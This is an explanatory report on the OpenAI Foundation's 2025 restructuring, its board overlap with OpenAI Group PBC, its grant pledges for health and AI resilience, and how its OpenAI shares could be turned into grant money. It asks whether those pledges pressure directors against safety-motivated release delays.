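# The OpenAI Foundation's grant pledges as a pressure against slowing OpenAI

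## The charity, the company and the argument in question

The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. It is also one of the company's largest owners, and held 26% of the shares when the present structure took effect in October 2025. The Foundation has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for work that helps society cope with the risks of AI, and it expects its shares to pay for its philanthropy. A committee of its board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model that looks too dangerous. Holding a model back could lower the value of the shares and so reduce the money available for grants. The question is whether the pledges give the Foundation's directors a reason, or an excuse, to resist a delay that is needed for safety.

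### From nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its purpose, the Mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and training large models costs a great deal, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft pledged $1 billion at about the same time, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The nonprofit kept control of the business through a management company it wholly owned, OpenAI GP LLC.

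Investors in the subsidiary agreed to cap their returns, with any profit above 100 times the value of their original holding going to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit's ordinary equity stake was about 2%, according to 2023 press reports used in the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups. The nonprofit's own activity shrank after the subsidiary was created. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

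The nonprofit controlled the company, at least on paper. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair afterward, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The company would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. The change depended on two state attorneys general not objecting. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened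 a review in October 2024 and worked on it with Rob Bonta of California. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bonta and OpenAI settled their terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and OpenAI announced the finished deal the next day.

OpenAI calls the deal a recapitalization, a rearrangement of a company's ownership. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the Mission is now the purpose of both bodies. The deal also removed the caps on returns and gave every owner the same ordinary kind of stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, current and former employees and investors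 owned 47% at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and the Foundation 26%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The new ownership changed the charity's incentives. The nonprofit previously had 2% of the equity and a claim on profits above a very high ceiling, so it stood to gain mainly if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and ordinary changes in the company's value made little difference to it. It now holds 26% of the ordinary stock, and its wealth rises and falls with the share price. OpenAI presents this link as a strength, a way of "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth".

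The control that the attorneys general preserved matters just as much. Under the December 2024 plan, the charity would have had money but no special say over releases, so it could hardly have sacrificed one for the other. The October 2025 deal left one board with both the shares and the power to stop a release. In that sense, the conflict between grants and caution is a side effect of a concession OpenAI's critics wanted.

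### Two boards, mostly the same people

The Foundation exercises its control through the company's directors. It alone appoints them, and it can remove them at any time. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's certificate of incorporation, notes that other shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove directors and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against removal, they would need about nine-tenths of all the other shares.

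Most of the people who hold this power over the company's board also sit on it. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* listed nine Foundation directors at closing, eight of whom also sat on the company's board. One of the eight, the economist Larry Summers, does not appear on OpenAI's later list. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors for both boards, and another appointment in September brought the Foundation's total to eleven.

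Nine of the eleven now hold both seats: Taylor, who chairs both boards; Altman, the company's chief executive; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who once led the Gates Foundation; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive; David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank; and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY. Vélez and Vince joined in July. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took their appointment as a sign that OpenAI is preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange, perhaps in 2027. A listing would put a daily public price on the asset meant to fund the grants.

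The two directors without a seat on the company's board are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Foundation committee that oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt a release. Jennings made it a condition of the deal that the committee's chair stay off the company's board. She had said she wanted the Mission to take priority over the company's financial interests, and the condition serves that aim because the person who leads decisions about stopping a release does not owe investors the duties of a company director. Kolter attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer and receives the same information as its directors. The condition covers only the chair. OpenAI says that when Kolter joined the committee, its members included Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone and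 Seligman, all of whom now sit on both boards.

Jennings also required that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, have no seat on the company's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. OpenAI said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in a September update that OpenAI had still not named anyone after ten months. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC, with an observer's place at the company. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI systems act in line with human interests, and led such research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

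OpenAI therefore met the deadline with seven weeks to spare by recruiting an outsider, and no sitting director gave up a seat on the company's board. The proportion of Foundation directors who also sit on that board fell slightly, from eight in nine to nine in eleven. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, grades this as meeting the minimum requirements "but not the intent". The Foundation defends Christiano's appointment by saying that people who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance.

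A director who sits only on the Foundation's board has no duties to Microsoft or the other investors. The pledges still bear on that director, because the Foundation made them and has to pay them. Kolter and Christiano are well placed to withstand ordinary commercial pressure, but the grants could put as much pressure on them as on anyone else on the board.

### The argument, step by step

A safety-motivated delay means holding back the training, deployment or release of a model because of its risks. The argument that the Foundation's pledges weigh against such a delay has five steps.

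1. The Foundation has promised grants. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced the $25 billion commitment on the day the deal became public. WTOP News noted that it came without a time frame, so the evidence to look for is what the Foundation has since approved and paid out, and whether any date binds it.

2. The grants depend on the share price. This is OpenAI's own account: the more the company succeeds, Taylor wrote, the more the Foundation's equity will be worth, and the Foundation will use that equity to fund its philanthropy. How closely the grants follow the price depends on the size of the stake beside the pledge, on how easily the Foundation can sell shares for cash, and on the terms of the warrant.

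3. A delay lowers the price. OpenAI's valuation around its pauses in 2026 is the nearest thing to a test. That summer the company paused some training and evaluation work as Astra, a forthcoming model, approached a critical level of hacking ability. In September Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, against $130 billion at closing. The shares might have risen further without the pauses, so the figure does not refute this step, but it does show that a pause need not wipe out a year's gains.

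4. A delay therefore costs patients and the public. This holds only if the Foundation would have spent the money that the delay destroyed, and if the loss outweighs the harm that the delay prevents. Other charities that live off a single company's stock offer some record of how far a fall in the price reaches the people their grants serve.

5. Directors therefore may, or should, count that cost when they decide on a delay. The law bears directly on this step, because the company's charter tells its directors to consider only the Mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore the financial interests of stockholders. The Foundation is a charity pursuing the Mission and also a stockholder. Much depends on whether its grant money falls under the first description or the second.

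Saying that directors should count the grants is a stronger claim than saying that they may. If directors may count the grants, they break no duty by mentioning them when discussing whether to release a model. If directors should count them, one who votes for a delay without asking how it would affect the grants has neglected part of the job.

The argument leaves out one of the two ways in which the Foundation can serve the Mission. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on the money, and that it is equally important whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders envisioned. The Foundation can serve the Mission through grants, but also directly, by using its control over releases to keep a dangerous model away from the public. All of humanity stands to benefit from both, yet the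 argument includes only the grant money that could be lost by using that control, and not the harm that using it could prevent.

Not For Private Gain warned of a similar pressure in November 2025. It wrote that the warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises tenfold in time, gives the Foundation an incentive to favour speed where caution might serve the public better, and could bias the SSC's decisions on releasing models. That warning concerns the Foundation's finances, but a pledge to cure diseases also lets a director argue for speed on behalf of patients.

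### Feeling the pressure, citing it and being right to act on it

The claim that the pledges create pressure against delay could mean that directors would feel that pressure, that they could cite the grants publicly to defend a decision, or that they would be right to consider the grants when deciding. Each could be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

The best direct evidence of whether this board's directors would feel the pressure is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early backer, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its mission. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. This counts against a strong pressure, but the testimony comes from the committee's own chair, and the dates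 of the requests are not public, so some or all of them may predate the pledge.

Some directors also have other interests that could lead them to oppose a delay. *OpenAI Report Card* cites trial evidence that Altman and D'Angelo personally hold equity in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract, and Not For Private Gain notes that the companies Vélez and Vince run are OpenAI customers. If one of these directors opposed a delay, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the grants played a part.

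A director could cite the grants in public without any such feeling, and one who wanted a release for commercial reasons could still talk about patients. The charter rule may even encourage this, because it rules out appeals to investors' returns on a safety question, while an appeal to cures at least sounds like an appeal to the Mission. Evidence that directors use the argument this way would come from what they and OpenAI said publicly when they defended the restructuring and when the company paused or declined to pause.

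Whether directors would be right to act on the grants depends on the law and on how the loss compares with the danger. A director could be legally entitled to consider the grants and still give them very little weight. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". On that estimate, avoiding a delay to a few billion dollars of medical research could hardly justify a release that added to the risk. A colleague who thought the danger remote could accept the same five steps and vote for the release, but the two would be disagreeing mainly about the danger.

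## What the Foundation has promised and what it has paid

The pressure that the Foundation's grant pledges put on a decision about a delay depends on how much of the money it owes to specific recipients, and by when. The Foundation has not yet committed most of the $25 billion to particular recipients. But it has kept its smaller promises, and its grants grew very quickly in 2026.

### The promises in order

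Until 2025 the nonprofit gave away little. It made about $7.6 million in grants in 2024, including, according to Observer, $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It received $4,433 in contributions that year, according to WTOP News. At the start of 2025 it had about $14 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

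While OpenAI was negotiating its new structure in 2025, it set up a temporary commission to advise on the nonprofit's giving. The members, who included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, recommended greatly increasing the nonprofit's resources. The first result was the People-First AI Fund, which the nonprofit launched in September 2025 with $50 million for community organisations. Nearly 3,000 applied. In December the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them, an average of about $195,000 each. The grants were unrestricted, so recipients can spend them on any part of their work.

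The Foundation awarded the other $9.5 million in the spring of 2026. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* names the recipients, most of them in health care. They include Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which uses AI to look for new uses for approved drugs. The Foundation had awarded all the money it first promised within about eight months.

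The undated $25 billion pledge came between the launch of that fund and its first awards. The Foundation has since called it an "initial $25 billion commitment across two programs" on its website, which suggests that more may follow. But Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI*, a June 2026 post, that the Foundation "expects to invest" the money "in the years ahead". His wording makes the $25 billion sound more like a forecast than a commitment.

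On 24 March 2026, five months after the recapitalization, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Several news outlets reported this as a pledge to give away $1 billion, but "invest" could also cover work by the Foundation's own staff.

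In late May the Foundation added an "initial $250M" for workers and the economy, which Siddarth and Zaremba announced in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. The money is for grants, partnerships and direct work. Part of it will pay for better measurement of how AI changes jobs and wages, and part will help people who lose work, for example by testing wider insurance against lost wages. The rest will go to longer-term ideas for sharing the gains from AI, such as public wealth funds modelled on those of Norway and Alaska. The first projects were due later in 2026, but Siddarth and Zaremba gave no schedule for the remaining money.

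The Foundation made two more announcements before the anniversary of the recapitalization. In August it committed $100 million to a single health coalition, and on 1 October it named 163 nonprofits, in 35 states and Washington, D.C., that would share a second $50 million from the People-First AI Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes these grants as unrestricted and "product-agnostic", meaning recipients need not use OpenAI's tools or any other AI.

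Several of these figures overlap, so adding them together would overstate what the Foundation has promised. Taylor's $1 billion includes early spending towards the $25 billion, and the Foundation counts the second People-First round as part of the $1 billion. The $250 million probably overlaps with the $1 billion, since jobs and the economy are among the areas Taylor named, but it probably does not count towards the $25 billion. Zaremba describes the economic work as a separate programme within the same broad agenda.

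The overlap also limits how fast the Foundation can be paying out the $25 billion. If it spent exactly $1 billion a year, all of it on health and resilience, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfil. At that rate it would take longer, because some of the $1 billion goes to jobs and community groups. The Foundation presumably means to speed up. In March it was still hiring and had no executive director.

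### Curing diseases

Jacob Trefethen runs the Foundation's Life Sciences and Curing Diseases programme. He previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker. Taylor set out three starting areas for the programme. The first is Alzheimer's disease. The second is public health data, where the Foundation will pay partners to build open datasets and open some closed ones. The third covers diseases that kill or disable many people but attract little research money, where the Foundation began by planning a workshop for AI researchers and disease experts.

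Alzheimer's funding is the furthest advanced of the Foundation's pledges. Trefethen wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* in April 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. He argued that the disease suits AI because it seems to have many interacting causes, including genetic risk, misfolded proteins and inflammation, which researchers have struggled to study together. He noted that more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs have entered clinical trials since 2000, and almost all failed or had unwanted side effects.

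The work he described runs from basic biology to patients:

- With researchers such as those at the Arc Institute, the Foundation wants to build a causal map of the disease. Scientists expose small lab-grown models of brain tissue to combinations of genetic and environmental risks, measure the results, and use them to train AI models that suggest the next experiment.
- The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, led by the Nobel laureate David Baker, designs candidate drugs with AI. Neurologists at Mass General Brigham are among the partners for laboratory tests.
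- EvE Bio, a nonprofit, is a partner in building open datasets that help predict how drugs act in the body.
- The University of California, San Francisco, is a partner in finding biomarkers, measurable signs of disease in blood or other samples, which can speed up diagnosis and show whether a drug is working.
- The Foundation also wants to test treatments whose patents have expired, such as the shingles vaccine, and cheap compounds such as lithium orotate. Companies have little reason to pay for these trials because they could not charge much for the result.

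Trefethen gave no amount for any institution. He presented the partners as examples, so they may not match the six grantees exactly. He warned that some experiments would fail and did not promise quick results.

The largest grant to a single named recipient is also for health, but came from a different programme. Anna Makanju, who was OpenAI's vice president of global impact before she joined the Foundation, announced the $100 million commitment to the Common Health Coalition in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* on 13 August 2026. The coalition, an American network of health organisations, will use AI tools to find people with hepatitis C who have dropped out of care and bring them back for treatment. A highly effective cure has existed for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated.

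The project begins in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. According to the American Hospital Association, which supports the project, it aims to at least double cure rates in eight states and localities within two years. Makanju did not say whether the money counts towards the $25 billion. The project matters for any argument that weighs a delay against the interests of patients, because its funding affects patients unusually directly. The cure already exists, and a loss of funding could leave particular people untreated. In the Alzheimer's programme, any benefit to patients is years away, and nobody can yet identify who would receive it.

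### AI resilience

Zaremba moved to the Foundation in March 2026, after more than a decade at OpenAI. He had led its early robotics work and started the team behind what became its reasoning models, according to an interview in Sources, a technology newsletter. Taylor first assigned him the safety of AI models, biological threats, and the effects of AI on children and young people. By June Zaremba had added cybersecurity.

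On biological threats, the Foundation prefers defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. AI might help someone design an unfamiliar germ that defences against known diseases could fail to stop. On cybersecurity, Zaremba wants to help important organisations that cannot afford the defences large companies buy. The work on young people begins with independent research into how AI affects their learning, relationships and development, which could inform safety standards for products and schools.

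For model safety, the Foundation plans to fund independent institutions that test AI models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and research on keeping models under human control. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team thought this last problem, alignment, was most of what it needed to solve, and that he now sees it as one part of a larger task.

If a delay lowered the value of the Foundation's shares, it might also reduce the Foundation's grants for safety research. A director could therefore argue against a delay on safety grounds as well as on behalf of patients. The weakness of this argument is that a delay addresses a particular model that looks dangerous now, while the grants mostly build knowledge and institutions that would help later. The Foundation would also be paying outside testers to judge an industry in which it is a major shareholder, so they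 would need some protection to criticise OpenAI freely.

In June Zaremba said the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He did not name the recipients but said the Foundation would do so soon. Together with the Alzheimer's grants, that makes a little over $230 million for the two programmes covered by the $25 billion pledge, slightly less than 1% of the pledge.

### From pledge to payment

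The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from tax filings. The Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the same total. Nearly all of that money came from the first People-First round. The company's own research grants, such as a call for proposals on AI and mental health that Newsday put at $2 million, are separate from the Foundation's promises.

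The evidence for 2026 is weaker. In early December two Chinese news sites reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The reports were 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) and 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. 钛媒体 attributed the figures to the Foundation's new tax filing, which cannot be the source because it covers only 2025. The numbers may have come from a Foundation spokesperson, but neither site says so.

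The Foundation's own announcements support part of the $1 billion total. Between April and October 2026 it announced about $390 million in grants or commitments: $100 million for Alzheimer's, $130 million for resilience, $100 million for the hepatitis C project, and about $60 million from the two People-First rounds. If the Foundation had also approved the whole $250 million for the economy, the total would reach about $640 million. The remaining $360 million would have to come from grants that it had not announced, or had announced less prominently. That is quite possible, since charities often approve grants months before they publicise them, but the $1 billion figure still needs confirmation.

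| Grants or promise | Pledged | Approved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants, 2024 | No public pledge | $7.6 million | $7.6 million |
| All grants, 2025 | See the separate pledges below | About $41 million | Up to $41 million |
| All grants, April to early December 2026 | At least $1 billion by March 2027 | About $1 billion, according to press reports | Several hundred million dollars, according to press reports |
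| People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | $50 million | No separate figure |
| Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion, no date | More than $230 million in final stages by June 2026 | No separate figure |
| Workers and the economy | $250 million, no date | No grants named at launch | No separate figure |
| Common Health Coalition | $100 million | $100 million | No separate figure |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | $50 million | No separate figure |

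The first three rows give totals for a period, and the others break out particular promises, so the rows overlap. If the December reports are accurate, the Foundation approved about 24 times as much in eight months as it had granted in all of 2025, and it met its one dated target almost four months early, counting approvals rather than payments. Payments lagged behind approvals, which is normal for research grants paid in instalments.

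### Who could enforce a promise

Whether the Foundation could delay or reduce any of this depends on how far each promise has moved from announcement to agreement. In the United States, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A donor who promises a gift gets nothing in return, so the promise is usually unenforceable. Courts are more willing to enforce promises to charities. Some look hard for something the charity gave in return, and some enforce a promise because the charity acted on it and would suffer if the donor withdrew.

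Whether a court will enforce a promise to a charity depends heavily on the details, as two cases show. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), a woman had promised a college $5,000 after her death, paid $1,000 of it early, and then changed her mind. New York's highest court made her estate pay the rest. It reasoned that the college had taken on a duty to set up the memorial fund she wanted in her name when it accepted the first payment. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), a dying man had orally promised a synagogue $25,000, and the synagogue had put the money in its budget. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce the promise, because the man had received nothing in return and the budget entry showed only that the synagogue expected the money.

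The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, goes further than either decision. It would make a written or spoken pledge to a charity binding even without proof that the charity had relied on it. Many courts have not accepted that rule, and even under it the promise must be made to somebody.

When Taylor announced the $25 billion pledge, he said how much the Foundation would spend and on what, but he did not promise any of it to a particular hospital, university or laboratory. Neither a researcher hoping for a grant nor a patient would have a contract to sue on. The same is true of the $1 billion and of the $250 million for the economy until the Foundation picks recipients.

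The state attorneys general who supervise charities have more power, but for a different problem. They can go to court if a charity's directors waste its assets or use them for private benefit. Spending the money more slowly, or moving some of it from Alzheimer's to biosecurity, probably wouldn't count as either, because both causes serve the Foundation's purpose and directors have wide discretion over timing. Terms that an attorney general negotiates are easier to enforce. Jennings's conditions on board membership are closer to such terms than a sum the chair announced in a post is.

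Tax law does not set a deadline either. A private foundation in the United States must generally distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year. According to the New York Times report, the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so this rule does not apply to it. The Foundation valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. Under the rule, 5% of that would be more than $8 billion a year, about eight times the Foundation's target for the year to March 2027.

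A commitment to a named organisation is firmer, even before anyone signs. The Common Health Coalition has announced that it will receive $100 million, and its partners have set targets on that basis. If the coalition hired staff or signed contracts in reliance on the promise, and the Foundation then withdrew, it would have a much better case than the synagogue had. The case would still depend on what the Foundation had told the coalition and what the coalition had spent.

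A signed grant agreement usually names the recipient, the amount and the payment dates, and requires the recipient to use the money for a stated purpose and report on its work. A recipient that meets the conditions can sue for an instalment the funder refuses to pay. Funders often tie later payments to progress, and some agreements let the funder stop paying if its own money runs short. The Foundation's announcements do not give these terms, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the reported $1 billion it could cancel if its shares fell in value.

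The Foundation's next tax filing, for 2026, should show how much it firmly owes. American accounting rules require a charity to record an unconditional promise of money to another organisation as a debt when it makes the promise, even if it will pay years later. An intention to give does not count as a debt, and a conditional grant counts only once the recipient has met the conditions. The 2025 filing became public only in December 2026, so the 2026 filing may not appear until late 2027.

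On the December figures, less than $1 billion of the approved grants is unpaid, and the Foundation's ordinary shares were worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation could pay those grants even after a very large fall in the share price, provided that it could turn enough shares into cash. It could spread the rest of the $25 billion over more years without breaking any contract. A director could fairly tell colleagues that a delay might make some grants later or smaller, but would be wrong to say that it would force the Foundation to default on its promises, because it has no legal obligation to pay almost all of the money.

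## How OpenAI shares become grant money

Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, which does not trade on any exchange. To pay a hospital or a laboratory, the Foundation has to find a buyer for some of its shares, borrow against them, or get money directly from OpenAI. The choice affects how much a delay at OpenAI would matter to the grants. A fall in the share price reduces what the Foundation gets from a sale, but it might not affect a gift from the company.

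### What the Foundation owns

On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held OpenAI equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, as quoted by Slashdot. The total is more than either Harvard University or the Gates Foundation has. The rights are almost certainly the warrant, because OpenAI has described no other such rights.

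Both figures are estimates. In October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, so 26% was worth $130 billion. If the Foundation still owned 26% at the end of the year, its equity figure of about $140 billion implies that OpenAI was worth about $539 billion. The next funding round didn't close until March 2026, so the extra $10 billion probably reflects an appraisal rather than a price investors had paid.

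Press accounts of the filing give no figure for the Foundation's cash, but the form has a line for it, and American charities must give a copy to anyone who asks. The grants the Foundation awarded in 2025 totaled about $27 million more than it had at the start of the year. Either it received at least that much during the year, or it had not paid all the grants by December. Ordinary donations are an unlikely source, since the nonprofit received almost none in 2024.

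### Selling shares while OpenAI is private

Shareholders in a private company usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. OpenAI does this through tender offers, in which eligible shareholders may sell at a set price. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026), an article on the German finance site finanzen.net, gives the sizes of the last three tender offers and of the March 2026 funding round.

| Date | Transaction | Amount | Valuation of OpenAI | Buyers |
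|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tender offer | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Outside investors |
| October 2025 | Tender offer | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| March 2026 | Funding round | $122 billion | $852 billion | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | Tender offer | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself, reportedly |

More than 600 current and former employees sold shares in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Only those who had held their shares for at least two years could sell. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request, and about 75 people sold the maximum. The sellers in August 2026 were again current and former staff. Neither account lists the Foundation as a seller.

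The terms OpenAI set for its employees would not suit a large charity. A $30 million cap would not have covered the first People-First round, and a two-year holding period, if it ran from the recapitalization, would prevent the Foundation from selling until October 2027. But OpenAI could set different terms for the Foundation. A tender could probably cover the Foundation's current rate of spending, since $1 billion is about a seventh of the August sale. Raising the full $25 billion this way would be much harder, because it is almost twice the last two tenders combined.

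The Foundation could also sell to investors during a funding round. Investors usually buy new shares and the company keeps the money, but they can agree to buy some existing shares as well. There seems to be enough demand, as $1 billion is less than 1% of what investors put in that March. But money spent on the Foundation's shares does not go to the company, which still spends more than it earns. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of that choice. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition formed to challenge OpenAI's restructuring, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether the charity was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

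Third, the company could buy shares from the Foundation, as it did from its staff in August. This would need no outside investor, but it would use up the company's cash.

The Foundation appears able to make all three kinds of sale, but there is no public report that it has made any. The California Attorney General's memorandum protects the special shares that give the Foundation its control, and does not limit sales of its ordinary shares. OpenAI mentions no holding period in its description of the structure. However, private companies often require shareholders to get the company's approval before selling, and the Foundation may have agreed to such a term in nonpublic documents.

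### Selling after a stock-market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a possible listing with the US securities regulator, which can review them before the public sees them. OpenAI set no date and said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. According to Walter, observers took the August tender as a sign that a listing was not imminent. Inside Philanthropy (2026) calls it unusual for a charity to steer a company through a listing, so there is little precedent for how the Foundation would handle its shares.

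A listing might not give the Foundation cash right away. It could sell some shares in the offering if the company and its banks agreed. Existing owners normally sign a lock-up, a promise to the banks not to sell their remaining shares for a set period, often 180 days. If OpenAI listed in early 2027, the Foundation might not be able to sell on the market until the second half of that year, after the deadline for its $1 billion target.

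Securities rules would then limit how fast the Foundation could sell. A shareholder that controls a listed company can generally sell no more than 1% of the shares in any three months, or the average weekly trading volume if that is higher, unless it registers a larger sale with the regulator. At a valuation of $852 billion, 1% is about $8.5 billion. In one quarter, the Foundation could raise enough for several years of grants at the present rate, and it could raise the whole $25 billion in about nine months, though selling that quickly might push the price down.

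Inside information could be a bigger obstacle during a delay. American law forbids insiders to sell shares while they know something important that buyers do not. If the SSC blocked a major release, the Foundation's directors would know before investors did, and the Foundation might have to stop selling until OpenAI announced the decision. It could avoid most of the problem by fixing a schedule of sales in advance, as executives of listed companies often do.

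### Borrowing, dividends and help from the company

The Foundation could borrow against its shares, although there is no report that it has. Lenders advance only part of the value of a volatile stock. If they advanced a fifth, a $1 billion loan would require $5 billion of shares, less than 3% of the stake. At 6% interest, the loan would cost $60 million a year, more than the Foundation gave away in 2025. Borrowing would also make the Foundation more vulnerable to a fall in the share price, because lenders can usually demand more collateral, or sell the shares they hold, if the shares lose value.

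OpenAI could legally pay dividends, but it is unlikely to do so. Because every owner now has a proportional claim on the company, OpenAI could not easily pay a dividend to the Foundation alone. If the Foundation owns about 22%, OpenAI would have to pay out about $4.5 billion in total for the Foundation to receive $1 billion. OpenAI is still using investors' money to build computing capacity, and there is no report that it has paid a dividend.

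The memorandum with the California Attorney General already requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable services and resources free of charge, including staff, research and AI models. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The memorandum's list of examples does not include cash but is not exhaustive, so the Foundation might be able to claim money as a "resource". Even without cash, free staff and software reduce the amount the Foundation has to raise, and the company owes this help whatever its share price. The company could also choose to donate money.

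### Where the 2026 grant money came from

The source of the cash for the Foundation's 2026 grants is not public. The Foundation reportedly paid out several hundred million dollars between April and early December, many times what it had at the start of 2025. According to *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news outlet 科创板日报, a spokesperson said the OpenAI shares would support the Foundation's mission. The report mentions no sale.

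The nonprofit launched the first People-First fund with $50 million in September 2025, the month before it received any ordinary shares. It had started the year with about $14 million, so the company most likely supplied the difference. The company may have continued to give money in 2026 or bought some of the Foundation's shares, or investors may have bought them during the March round. The public facts are consistent with any of these.

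The Foundation's tax filing for 2026 should help show where its grant money came from, because charities must report gifts separately from the proceeds of selling investments. If the company gave the money, the share price had no direct effect on the year's grants, although a company short of cash would have had less to give. If the Foundation sold shares, a later delay at OpenAI cannot reduce the cash it has already received.

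### How the warrant works

The warrant cannot pay for grants soon. On OpenAI's account, it works as follows:

1. In October 2025 the Foundation received a contractual right to shares in the future. The right does not reduce anyone else's percentage in the meantime.
2. The contract sets a share price that OpenAI must exceed. This is ten times a starting price, presumably the price at the recapitalization.
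3. The warrant expires after 15 years, in October 2040. If the share price is below the set price then, the Foundation gets nothing from it.
4. If the share price is higher, the Foundation receives additional shares, and the further the price has risen above the threshold, the more it receives.

OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" without giving a number, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. In a common warrant design, the holder receives W × (S − K) / S shares, where W is the number of shares the warrant covers, S is the final price and K is the set price. If W is 100 and K is $10, the Foundation would receive nothing at a final price of $9, 20 shares at $12.50 and 50 shares at $20. OpenAI's description fits this design, but the company has not confirmed that it is using it.

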